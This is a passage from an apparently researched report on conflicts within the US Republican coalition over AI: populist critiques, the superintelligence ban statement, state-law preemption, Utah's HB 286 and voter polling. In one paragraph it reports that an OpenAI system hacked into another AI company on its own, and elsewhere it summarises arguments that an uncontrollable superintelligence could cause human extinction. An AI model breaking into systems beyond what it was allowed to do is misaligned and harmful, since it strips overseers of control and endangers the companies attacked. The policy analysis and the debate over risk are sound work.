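Surveillance is part of the same complaint. Chronicles reported that Bannon called Palantir "really the villain" in AI and asked who financed and controlled its technology. The magazine added that the company had won at least $300 million in new business since Trump's re-election, and that Peter Thiel, the investor behind it, had put at least $10 million into Vance's Senate campaign. Palantir's backers are therefore close to the administration, but the magazine gave no evidence that Vance had influenced the contracts. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute, a right-wing organisation in Washington, told Stokes that she did not want Thiel leading her coalition because "he doesn't share my values."

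Sacks answered that competition among five companies made tyranny less likely. Stokes gave a better answer, because he shares Bannon's fear of centralised power. He wrote that the biggest laboratories warn about dangerous AI to present themselves as the only people fit to build it, so strict rules could protect them from smaller rivals. He would rather spread models that anyone can run and alter on their own computer. That would weaken the large companies, but it would add to worries about dangerous abilities, since users who can alter a model can also remove its safeguards.

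### Hawley against the transhumanists

Hawley combined work, power and religion in a single argument when he spoke at NatCon on 4 September. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* noted that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg sat next to Trump at a gathering of technology leaders a short distance away that day.

Hawley began with Gilgamesh, the king in a Mesopotamian epic who finds a plant that restores youth and then loses it to a snake. He read the story as a warning against trying to escape death. He argued that Silicon Valley's leaders pursue AI because they hope to overcome the limits of the body and eventually live "infinitely in the cloud". In his view, people with that hope look down on those who earn their living by physical labour, and AI already serves the project by replacing workers and enriching its owners. He concluded that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist"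 because, he said, the American republic rests on the worth and liberty of the common man.

Hawley relied mainly on the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted transhumanism in 1957 and wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took "a few of us" to mean an elite that would rule everyone else. But Huxley's words are weak evidence of what AI engineers want today, and Hawley named no living executive who agreed with Huxley.

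Hawley said that AI fulfils transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". If their beliefs don't matter, his argument rests on lost jobs and concentrated power, and someone could worry about both without mentioning transhumanism. He also predicted that genetically modified people would rule over unmodified ones in "a new kind of caste system" (UnHerd, 2025), but that fear is mainly about genetic engineering.

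The religious version of the argument is more consistent, because someone who believes that God set the limits of human life will think it wrong to try to remove them, even if the attempt works and everyone can afford it. Bovard, who gave the conference's opening speech, compared transhumanism to the serpent's promise in Genesis that Adam and Eve would be "as gods". Bannon told Stokes that the Holy Spirit makes people like God, and that man was trying to do the same work himself with AI. Joe Allen, a contributor to Bannon's *War Room*, also takes the religious view. He is a senior fellow at the campaign group Humans First, according to the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy.

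Yet a Christian can hold that belief and still want fast progress in AI. Bovard told NatCon that AI would be "the defining problem-solving technology of the 21st century" and that America should stay ahead of its adversaries in developing it. She objects to AI that replaces human knowledge, relationships or craft, but welcomes AI that helps people with their work. Pope Leo XIV wrote that innovation could be "a form of participation in the divine act of creation", and asked AI's builders to use moral judgement. The investor Marc Andreessen posted a mocking picture in response and later deleted it. The picture gave populists who wanted proof of the tech right's contempt for them much stronger evidence than Huxley had.

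The tech right mostly replies that AI is a tool and that critics have mistaken it for a creed. Sankar made this argument to Miller, and Stokes, himself a Christian, wrote that he and many others in AI have no fondness for transhumanism. The American Conservative suggested that the subject was prominent partly because it was appealing, since a boring threat would not have become "the centerpiece of so many NatCon speeches".

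In the more practical second half of his speech, Hawley proposed reserving most jobs for people, including driving, advising on critical medical treatment and acting as a legal agent. He also proposed property rights over personal data and the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Companies would have to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine, chatbots might have to check users' ages, and states would stay free to pass their own laws. He said the government should inspect all frontier AI systems, and 25 days later he introduced the bill that would set up the testing. Although the bill addresses loss of control, the speech barely hinted at that risk. Hawley mentioned superintelligence once, as something transhumanists want, and never suggested that they might be unable to control it.

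### The fear of superintelligence

Miller did make that argument. Like Beall before Congress, he said that engineers cannot see how an AI system reasons, so they cannot reliably give it human aims. A system far cleverer than people might then wipe them out, and Miller put the chance of extinction at well over 50 per cent if anyone built one. He wanted governments to shut down the development of such systems everywhere.

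The percentage is a personal judgement, and nobody has a method for measuring it. The claim that engineers cannot yet determine a model's aims has better support, since the White House admitted in its action plan that people understand these systems poorly.

Miller had found that audiences think of extinction as remote, so he spent most of his talk on what would go wrong if humanity survived. He chose examples to suit his conservative audience. He warned that machines with Silicon Valley's values would teach children, nobody would have a job, artificial partners would replace husbands and wives, and people would worship a new god. Miller calls himself an agnostic, accepts some genetic selection, and went to the conference to win conservatives over to a cause whose activists mostly lean left. His belief in the danger is sincere and long-standing, but he brought it to national conservatism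 from outside the movement.

Bannon expressed the same fear in his closing remarks at NatCon, where he said that AI could have "tremendous upsides" but that people were looking into "a bottomless pit" whose dangers nobody understood. In December 2025 he told Blaze Media that "we are summoning the demon" and that people could not reverse course once they had gone down this path. Stokes interpreted the demon as the superintelligence that worries Eliezer Yudkowsky, an atheist researcher. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that a self-improving AI would kill people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Bannon's argument about irreversibility does not depend on Miller's percentage, because even a modest chance of a permanent mistake is a reason to ask the public first.

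The administration was unmoved. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, dismissed "existential risk", and in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Stokes compared talk of demons to boys telling ghost stories around a campfire. He does not believe in superintelligence, and said nobody can know how near it is, least of all AI specialists who judge progress by benchmark scores. By the same reasoning, Stokes cannot know that it is far away.

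Some of these arguments depend on future AI progress much more than others. Chatbots can already harm children, and government contractors can already use AI for surveillance. Companies can already do without some junior programmers, but replacing every trucker would require cheap driverless trucks that can handle all roads and weather, and ending human employment altogether would require something like AGI. The argument that a superintelligence could cause human extinction also depends on a system that does not yet exist. Hawley's claim about transhumanism is mainly about motives, so better models would neither prove nor refute it.

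However, loss of control is no longer only a future concern. AP reported that Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026 because one of its AI systems had hacked into another AI company on its own. That system was not a superintelligence, and the incident does not prove that a superintelligence would destroy humanity. But it makes the idea of an AI acting against its makers' wishes much harder to dismiss as fiction.

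### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute, which had also worked against the moratorium. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, so the ban would not cover today's chatbots or AI built for particular jobs in medicine, energy or education.

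The radio and television host Glenn Beck also signed. In *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, Dastin (2025) took Beck's and Bannon's support as a sign of growing unease on the populist right. Other signatories included the evangelical leaders Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore, who had been one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. Mark Beall, who had told Congress in June that the race to superintelligence could not be won, signed too. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of seven former members of Congress from both parties.

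Signatories interpreted the demand differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, which is hard to reconcile with the demand's use of the word "prohibition". Moore wanted companies to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" that cure diseases, without building machines smarter than people. A supporter of the AI dominance agenda could agree with much of Moore's position.

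The Statement also does not specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus, how to measure public support, or how an inspector would tell a forbidden system from a very capable permitted one. Those gaps made it easier for Bannon to sign alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. According to Dastin, opponents of such pauses in government and the industry argued that the worries were unwarranted and that acting on them would damage innovation and growth.

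### From warnings to approval before release

Bannon told Blaze Media in December 2025 that AI was "the central issue of our time" and that he expected it to dominate the 2026 midterm elections. In January he told Mitchell on *War Room* that the battle over AI was "by far the most vicious" he had seen in Washington.

His campaign soon had a vague programme, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The Future of Life Institute had been bringing together conservatives, progressives and unions, and a meeting in New Orleans ratified the declaration that January. The institute published it in March. Its principles include "Keeping Humans in Charge", a ban on AI monopolies, and democratic control over major changes. Someone who opposes monopoly and someone who fears extinction could both accept all of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) listed Bannon, Beck, Bernie Sanders and the consumer campaigner Ralph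 Nader among those who endorsed the declaration, but warned that the new allies did not necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears.

In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's supporters wrote to him calling for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Humans First organised the letter, and Bannon signed it along with the activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser.

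The letter went further than Hawley's bill, S. 2938, by calling for government "approval." The bill would let a company that cooperated with the tests release its model even if the results were alarming, while the letter's proposal would let the government refuse. The signatories compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation, where companies already need permission. The comparison is reasonable in terms of possible damage, but aviation regulators know much better what to test for. Clark had told the House committee in June 2025 that AI still lacked agreed tests. Without good tests, a government that required approval might block safe models and pass dangerous ones.

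The dangers named in the letter are also more modest than Bannon's demon. The signatories wrote that powerful models could help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. None of these requires a superintelligence or an AI that disobeys. This was probably the best argument to put to Trump, whose own action plan had warned about biological weapons and cyberattacks. The signatories also appealed to populist feeling by objecting to "unelected elites" who experiment on the public.

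Axios reported that most people in the White House still believed light regulation was the way to win the AI race, and that even officials who supported testing had backed away from requiring approval. But the White House was also considering several ways to regulate AI more strictly. Axios named three signatories, a broadcaster and two activists, none of whom held public office.

On 15 September 2026 Bannon spoke after Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, another event organised by the Future of Life Institute. Both demanded more human control over AI and attacked the industry's power, and Bannon said that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI development, and announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist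 Party before turning to regulation at home (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

The administration was not receptive to either of them. Trump had dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" the day before, AP reported, although Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had already called for more government oversight themselves. Speaker Mike Johnson warned against covering the problem "with red tape".

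### China and the Republican heartland

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about the tech right's favourite reply, that American restraint would help China. On this argument, Chinese companies would keep working while American ones waited for permission, and the country that led in AI would gain military and economic power over the other.

Bannon's proposed quarantine of China is meant to answer the objection that regulating American AI companies would cause the United States to lose its lead. It would keep China from getting American chips or copying American models. But a quarantine would slow China without stopping it, and Trump was prepared to let Nvidia sell chips there.

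Miller rejected the idea of a race between the United States and China. He argued that a Chinese superintelligence would end the Communist Party's power as surely as an American one would end the republic, so both governments would want to stop and neither would gain by cheating. His argument holds only if both governments believe that nobody can control a superintelligence. A government that thought it could control one would have a strong reason to build it in secret, so Sanders's treaty would need a way for each side to check on the other.

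Supporters of AI also appeal to the coalition's self-interest. In *MAGA Country Thriving From Tech AI Investments, But Risks Abound*, Steidler argued that Republican regions were particularly well placed to gain from AI, and that the quarrel between Bannon's side and the "tech bros" endangered the whole movement. Investment can help a region, but it does not resolve a parent's complaint about a chatbot or Miller's complaint about extinction.

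Data centres have economic drawbacks as well as benefits for the regions that host them. Bannon often warns that they are draining aquifers. Stokes called the water problem "essentially fake", saying data centres account for about 0.2 per cent of the country's freshwater consumption. He took concerns about electricity more seriously. The average household's monthly bill rose from $114 in 2014 to $142 in 2024, which he blamed mainly on an ageing grid because bills had been rising since long before ChatGPT. But data centres already used more than 4 per cent of the country's electricity in 2024, and he cited a projection that their consumption would more than double by 2030. Populists who blame AI for current bills are mostly wrong, but AI may raise future bills.

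Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that by November 2025 local candidates from both parties had won votes by campaigning against AI or for limits on its growth. Bannon expected the same to happen nationally in 2026. The Republicans lost both the House and the Senate in November 2026, and Bannon explained the defeat at a conference in New York that December. According to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Reveals Messy Stephen Miller Prediction*, he said that Trump had delivered on tariffs but not on ending wars, deporting immigrants or dealing with skilled-worker visas. The reported remarks did not mention AI.

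## What happened when the White House tried again to override state laws?

Congress turned down preemption a second time, so Trump tried to achieve part of it by executive order. In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but they gave up in early December because most Democrats and some Republicans opposed it. The order Trump signed on 11 December threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money, but it could not cancel their laws. A year later Congress had still not passed a statute overriding state AI laws. But White House pressure had helped to stop AI bills in several Republican-led states, including a Utah bill whose sponsor then unseated a state senator from his own party.

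### The defence bill

On 17 November, Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, revealed that Republican leaders were seeking support for a new ban, which they wanted to put in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress passes this bill every year and treats it as essential, so members often attach unrelated measures to it.

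Trump backed the idea the next evening on Truth Social. He wrote that state regulation threatened economic growth, and that without one federal standard China would "easily catch us in the AI race". He had stayed silent while the moratorium collapsed in July, so Republicans who resisted this time were openly defying him. That week FedScoop saw a draft executive order that would restrict funding for states with "onerous" AI laws and create a task force to sue states, so members of Congress knew that Trump might act without them.

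Several Republican governors objected to the push, including Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida, according to Bloomberg Government's *Republican governors criticize Trump push to ban state AI rules*. Sanders and Cox had signed the governors' letter against the moratorium in June, but DeSantis had not. Josh Hawley argued that the states protecting children from pornographers and traffickers were mostly Republican. "Why would we want to cut their legs out from under them?" he asked, according to The Washington Stand, a Christian news site.

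The leaders kept their wording private, which did not help their effort. As late as 4 December, it was unclear what the ban would have covered, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025), so opponents could reasonably assume it would resemble the ten-year moratorium. Jonathan Walter, a civil-rights advocate, told Quinlan that the proposal did not have "anything to do with defense".

The NDAA was also harder to use than the budget bill because Republicans needed Democratic votes to pass it in the Senate. Everett (2025) reported in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* that congressional leaders would not let an argument about AI stop it from passing. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the NDAA "wasn't the best place for this to fit". He explained that it was a bill "you have to build a separate coalition on", PYMNTS reported, and said leaders were still looking for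 another place. MeriTalk reported that the final text left preemption out.

Republican dissent probably mattered less in December than in July, when four Republican votes were enough. Senate Democrats could have blocked the defence bill by themselves, and the Republican objectors mainly gave their leaders another reason to avoid the fight.

### An order in place of a statute

Nine days after Scalise's concession, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. The list had to include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs", and laws that may force companies to disclose information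 in breach of the First Amendment. Trump singled out only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might make models give false results.

States on the list would lose access to some money from BEAD, the broadband programme that Cruz had tried to use in June. This restriction covers only "non-deployment funds", meaning money left over after states have paid for their networks. Trump also told agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. A state that already had an offending law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it received the money.

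The Federal Communications Commission would also consider overriding conflicting state laws with a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, would explain when a state law requiring changes to a model's truthful answers in effect requires deception. On that theory, the federal ban on deception would override the state law.

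A statute can override state law, and so can a regulation that an agency issues under powers Congress gave it, but an executive order only instructs the federal government's staff. If Congress had passed the moratorium in its original form, states would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws at once. Under the order, a state can keep enforcing its law until a judge blocks it, and the task force has to win in court separately for each law.

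A court can't strike down a state law just because it conflicts with the president's policy. The government's lawyers have to show that the law interferes unconstitutionally with commerce between states, conflicts with an existing federal regulation, or is unlawful for some other reason. The second argument is harder to make because the administration spent 2025 removing federal rules on AI, which left fewer for state laws to conflict with. Federal law also limits the threat to broadband money. Congress set the terms of BEAD, so the order withholds funds only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

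Trump partly acknowledged the problem in the order, writing that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws or ban states from regulating AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A later president could also revoke the order without Congress, as Trump had revoked Biden's.

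The order's exemption for child-safety laws applies only to the bill that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress, which "shall not propose preempting" lawful state rules on child safety. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law, or White House staff from lobbying against one, though commentators often described the order as sparing these laws.

### Pressure on Republican states

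Governors defied the order more readily than legislatures did. That December, DeSantis proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" for Florida that included data privacy, parental controls, consumer protections and limits on using people's names or likenesses without consent, according to The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of ’28*. The same concerns about children and consumers had motivated Blackburn in June. None of the listed provisions deals with loss of control over AI.

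The Florida Senate passed the bill in early March 2026, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it up, saying he shared the White House's view of state AI laws (Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026)). DeSantis, a governor with presidential ambitions, responded by adding AI to a special legislative session in April. He could not get a vote in the House even though Republicans controlled the legislature.

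The administration's resistance also stalled AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri, according to AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). Both states' governors had signed the June 2025 letter defending the states' right to regulate. In Ohio, Republican state representative Thad Claggett was rewriting a bill that would deny AI systems any form of legal personhood. He told Axios he would consult the White House only once the bill was ready.

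Claggett was one of 50 Republican state lawmakers who wrote to Trump in the first week of March. They were "deeply concerned" that officials were pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon AI bills. Their reasons included young people's safety and "mitigating risks at leading AI labs", the second of which went beyond most Republicans' arguments against the moratorium. They told Trump that state laws were consistent with conservative principles and with his own goals.

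The threat of lawsuits had its clearest effect in Colorado, a state run by Democrats. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, Broadband Breakfast reported. Before any court had ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a milder law that relies on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado may have had other reasons to retreat, but a state that expects a long and expensive case may change its law even if the federal government's arguments are weak.

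### Utah's "unfixable" bill

Cox had made regulating AI a priority in Utah and argued that protecting children from its harms was the states' job (Cabrera 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). The most ambitious bill of the 2026 session came from Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican in the state House who had worked in sales at Google and risen to manage a team that helped companies use an early AI model. He told AP that the experience had convinced him that big technology companies cared about "their bottom line". In 2025 he had written to Utah's senators to oppose the federal moratorium, and the state House's Republican leaders had joined the letter (FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*).

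His HB 286 would have applied to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Hawley's testing bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the heaviest duties fell on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. A company would also have needed a child-protection plan if its chatbot had a million monthly users and minors could foreseeably use it. Employees could have sued if their employer punished them for reporting dangers.

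The bill required less than Hawley's. A company would have written its own plan and kept its code and weights private, and no official would have tested the model. Fiefia presented the bill mostly as a way to protect children. He told the House about a teenager named Adam who had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life, and blamed a company that had rushed out its product to beat a competitor (UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026)).

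A Utah House committee approved the bill 8 to 0 on 27 January, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On 12 February the White House sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. The White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The only reason it gave was that the bill conflicted with "the Administration's AI Agenda".

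KUER (2026) reported that Michael McKell, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, said the White House had national security concerns but did not explain them when asked. House Speaker Mike Schultz told reporters he could understand the objection to a state "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". But the duties in Fiefia's bill fell on companies, not on the federal government. Schultz did not make the better argument that incident reports might reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

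PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a page on a legislative tracking site, shows that the House "circled" the bill, Utah's term for setting it aside without a vote, on 5 February, a week before the memo. The House sent it back to the Rules Committee on 3 March and killed it on 6 March, so it never reached the Senate. The tracker of the Better Utah Institute (2026) also places it in the House's file of bills not passed. This record contradicts several accounts that say or imply that the memo stopped the bill, as well as Broadband Breakfast's report that it died in the state Senate.

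The memo therefore cannot explain why the House first paused. Private pressure may explain it. Model Republic's newsletter article *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reported that White House officials had spent weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, though it is unclear whether those conversations began before 5 February. The memo better explains why the House never took the bill up again. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported the bill, told Axios that the memo had caused enough "confusion and conflicting opinions" to doom it.

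Fiefia had a second AI bill that session, HB 438, which would have restricted companion chatbots for minors. The White House memo did not mention it, and Schultz promised to move it forward. The state House passed it 68 to 1, but the state Senate rejected it 15 to 12 on 5 March, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026). Republicans dominate the state Senate, so some of the resistance to regulating AI in Utah evidently came from the state's own Republicans.

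### What one primary can show

By then Fiefia was challenging Dan McCay, a Republican state senator who agreed with the White House about HB 286. McCay told AP that fire, the wheel, cars and the internet "did not ruin society", and that the bill would have driven AI companies out of Utah. Fiefia made AI the centre of his campaign. When a voter asked him about defying Trump, he said that defending states' rights mattered most when a fellow Republican was in power.

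He won the 23 June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, 7,038 to 3,088, according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). By November he was senator-elect.

The result shows that a Republican could publicly oppose Trump on AI, talk about it constantly, and still win a Republican primary easily. It is much weaker evidence that AI was the reason Fiefia won. In KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026), Damon Cann, a political scientist at Utah State University, explained the result without mentioning AI. He pointed to voters' annoyance over McCay's part in designing a new state flag, and to Fiefia's energy and popularity. Fiefia also already represented some of the same voters in the House.

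Other Republican incumbents lost that night for different reasons. Cann thought that Stuart Adams, the state Senate's president, would have had an easy race without a controversial data-centre project called Stratos. Voters can oppose a data centre for its effects on their town without having a view on how companies should test AI models. In Fiefia's district, 10,126 people chose between two men who differed on AI and several other things. Only a survey of those voters' reasons could separate the effect of AI from the rest, and its findings would cover just one Utah district.

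### From a ceiling to a floor

The White House returned to Congress on 20 March 2026 with a legislative framework. It proposed overriding state laws that were "too burdensome", according to AP, while allowing some rules to protect children and copyright. This was closer to what Blackburn had wanted in July 2025, but it was only a proposal, and EPIC called it "light on protection".

Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a much more detailed proposal on 4 June. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have imposed a three-year override of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people used the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the override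 would cover a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and that the draft would "federalize" frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

In exchange, the largest developers, those with revenue above $500 million, would have to publish how they judged and managed catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Two other Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, joined in releasing the draft.

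Groups worried about catastrophic risk had to choose between these duties and the state laws the duties would replace. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the override. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft would turn the existing floor under state AI legislation into a federal ceiling, preventing states from responding to new dangers. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned Congress that technology companies would use the provision to challenge state laws in court.

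Trump had wanted the FTC to issue its policy statement within 90 days, by 11 March, but the commissioners did not propose one until 1 July, when they voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft. They argued that federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict, although Colorado had replaced that act seven weeks earlier. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement would in any case only set out the agency's own reading of the law, which judges could reject.

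On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, covering developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, set rules for their own AI purchases, and enforce general laws.

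If Utah had passed HB 286 after the FRONTIER Act became law, the bill's requirements for a safety plan and incident reports would have been invalid, while its requirement for a child-protection plan would probably have survived. Fiefia might not object to that division in principle. At a Washington panel on 1 December 2026, he said that states should handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He was much less willing to stop states from regulating for a fixed period while the technology changed, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

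Trahan changed the bill's approach on 19 November. Under her revised outline, a federal rule would override only weaker state laws, an arrangement known as floor preemption. If Congress gave companies 30 days to report an incident, for example, Utah could still require a report within 15. It would be harder to decide which law protected people more if a state required frequent audits and federal law required more thorough ones. Trahan had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

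A floor would give the industry little of what it wanted, because companies would still face different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the December panel that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information that could be used to do it. That is a difficulty, especially for small companies. His association's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is less persuasive, because nearly all of it is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster adoption of AI.

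### Won or delayed?

The dissenters have kept preemption out of federal law, and the delay has already improved their position. In 2025 they faced a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal protections attached. By late 2026 the leading House bill was being rewritten to let stricter state laws stand, and Democrats were about to take control of both chambers. The American Conservative reported that even Ted Cruz had told CNN that "we need substantially more regulation when it comes to AI", though he may still want Washington to write all the rules.

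Republicans deserve only part of the credit for this. Trahan is a Democrat, and the prospect of floor preemption depends on Democratic majorities. Hawley had defended state authority as a way to protect "mostly red states", but the state laws with the most significant duties for AI developers came from California and New York. The administration did not need preemption in Utah, Florida, Louisiana and Missouri, because Republican legislators there gave way to the administration or already agreed with it.

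Preemption could also return. Trump can veto a bill that sets federal minimum standards, and Democrats will not have the two-thirds majorities to override him. But they can block the federal limit on state laws that he wants, so states can still legislate for now. None of the three speakers on the December panel expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in 2027 as a member of the chamber that voted down his chatbot bill.

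## Do Republican voters share these concerns?

Many do, though they see less danger than Democrats do on most questions. In polls from autumn 2026, just over half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast and that the federal government was doing too little to regulate it, but only a quarter saw a high risk of human extinction. In an exit poll from the November 2026 elections, in which Republicans lost both chambers of Congress, 39 per cent of Republican voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That doesn't show what they wanted done, and most Republicans still voted for their own party.

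### Jobs, control and extinction

Public opinion of AI worsened after the 2025 fights in Congress. Napolitan News (2026) found that the share of people who thought AI was good for America fell from 48 to 39 per cent between July 2025 and March 2026, while the share who thought it was bad rose from 28 to 39 per cent. Those figures cover both parties, but Republicans were probably less worried when the Senate removed the moratorium than in the 2026 polls.

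The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of Republicans and Democrats said the government should give high priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten adults supported each priority. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported the results of an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, conducted on 9–13 October. A June survey of 1,033 registered voters, published by the communications firm Narrative Strategies, let people pick several worries from a list.

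| What respondents said | Republicans | Democrats | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the US is developing too quickly | 54% | 76% | Labow |
| The federal government does not do enough to regulate AI | 54% | 80% | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk that people lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 55% | 68% | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | 36% | 66% | The Pulse of NH |
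| High risk of human extinction | 24% | 40% | The Pulse of NH |
| Worried about job losses or changes in how people make a living | 47% | 50% | Narrative Strategies |
| Worried about children and teenagers using AI in unsafe ways | 46% | 48% | Narrative Strategies |
| Worried about humans losing control of powerful AI | 50% | 44% | Narrative Strategies |

Republican and Democratic voters barely differ on jobs. In the ABC poll, majorities of both also saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. Republican senators had hardly mentioned the subject when they opposed the moratorium. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, named job losses, including his own, as his chief concern.

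Republican politicians talked far more about children than about loss of control, but in the June figures their voters worried about the two roughly equally. More Republicans than Democrats chose loss of control, but with about 458 people in each group, the six-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The extinction question produced a much lower figure because respondents to the ABC poll rated the size of a risk, while those in the June survey said what worried them. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent might not call it "high" but could still want the government to test every powerful model. The 24 per cent therefore probably leaves out some Republicans who take catastrophic risk seriously. It may also include some who gave a pessimistic answer but thought no more about it.

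Fifty-four per cent of Republicans wanted more federal regulation, but the question did not cover whether federal rules should override state ones, so the result does not show support for either side in the preemption fight.

### China, Trump and the word "regulation"

Republicans seem much more supportive of oversight when pollsters present it as a matter of national security. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had lobbied against the moratorium and welcomed Hawley's testing bill, surveyed 750 Republican voters with the polling firm Morning Consult on 8–10 May 2026. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77 per cent supported letting the government test advanced AI systems before release, and 13 per cent opposed it.

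The wording and order of the questions probably encouraged that answer. ARI told respondents that "President Trump is considering a plan" for the tests, which were meant to find national security risks. It had just asked about "foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals, or hostile governments" using AI to harm Americans, which worried 83 per cent. Republicans were therefore judging their own president's idea for stopping people they had just said they feared. ARI also asked only about testing, not about the government approval that Bannon and his allies wanted.

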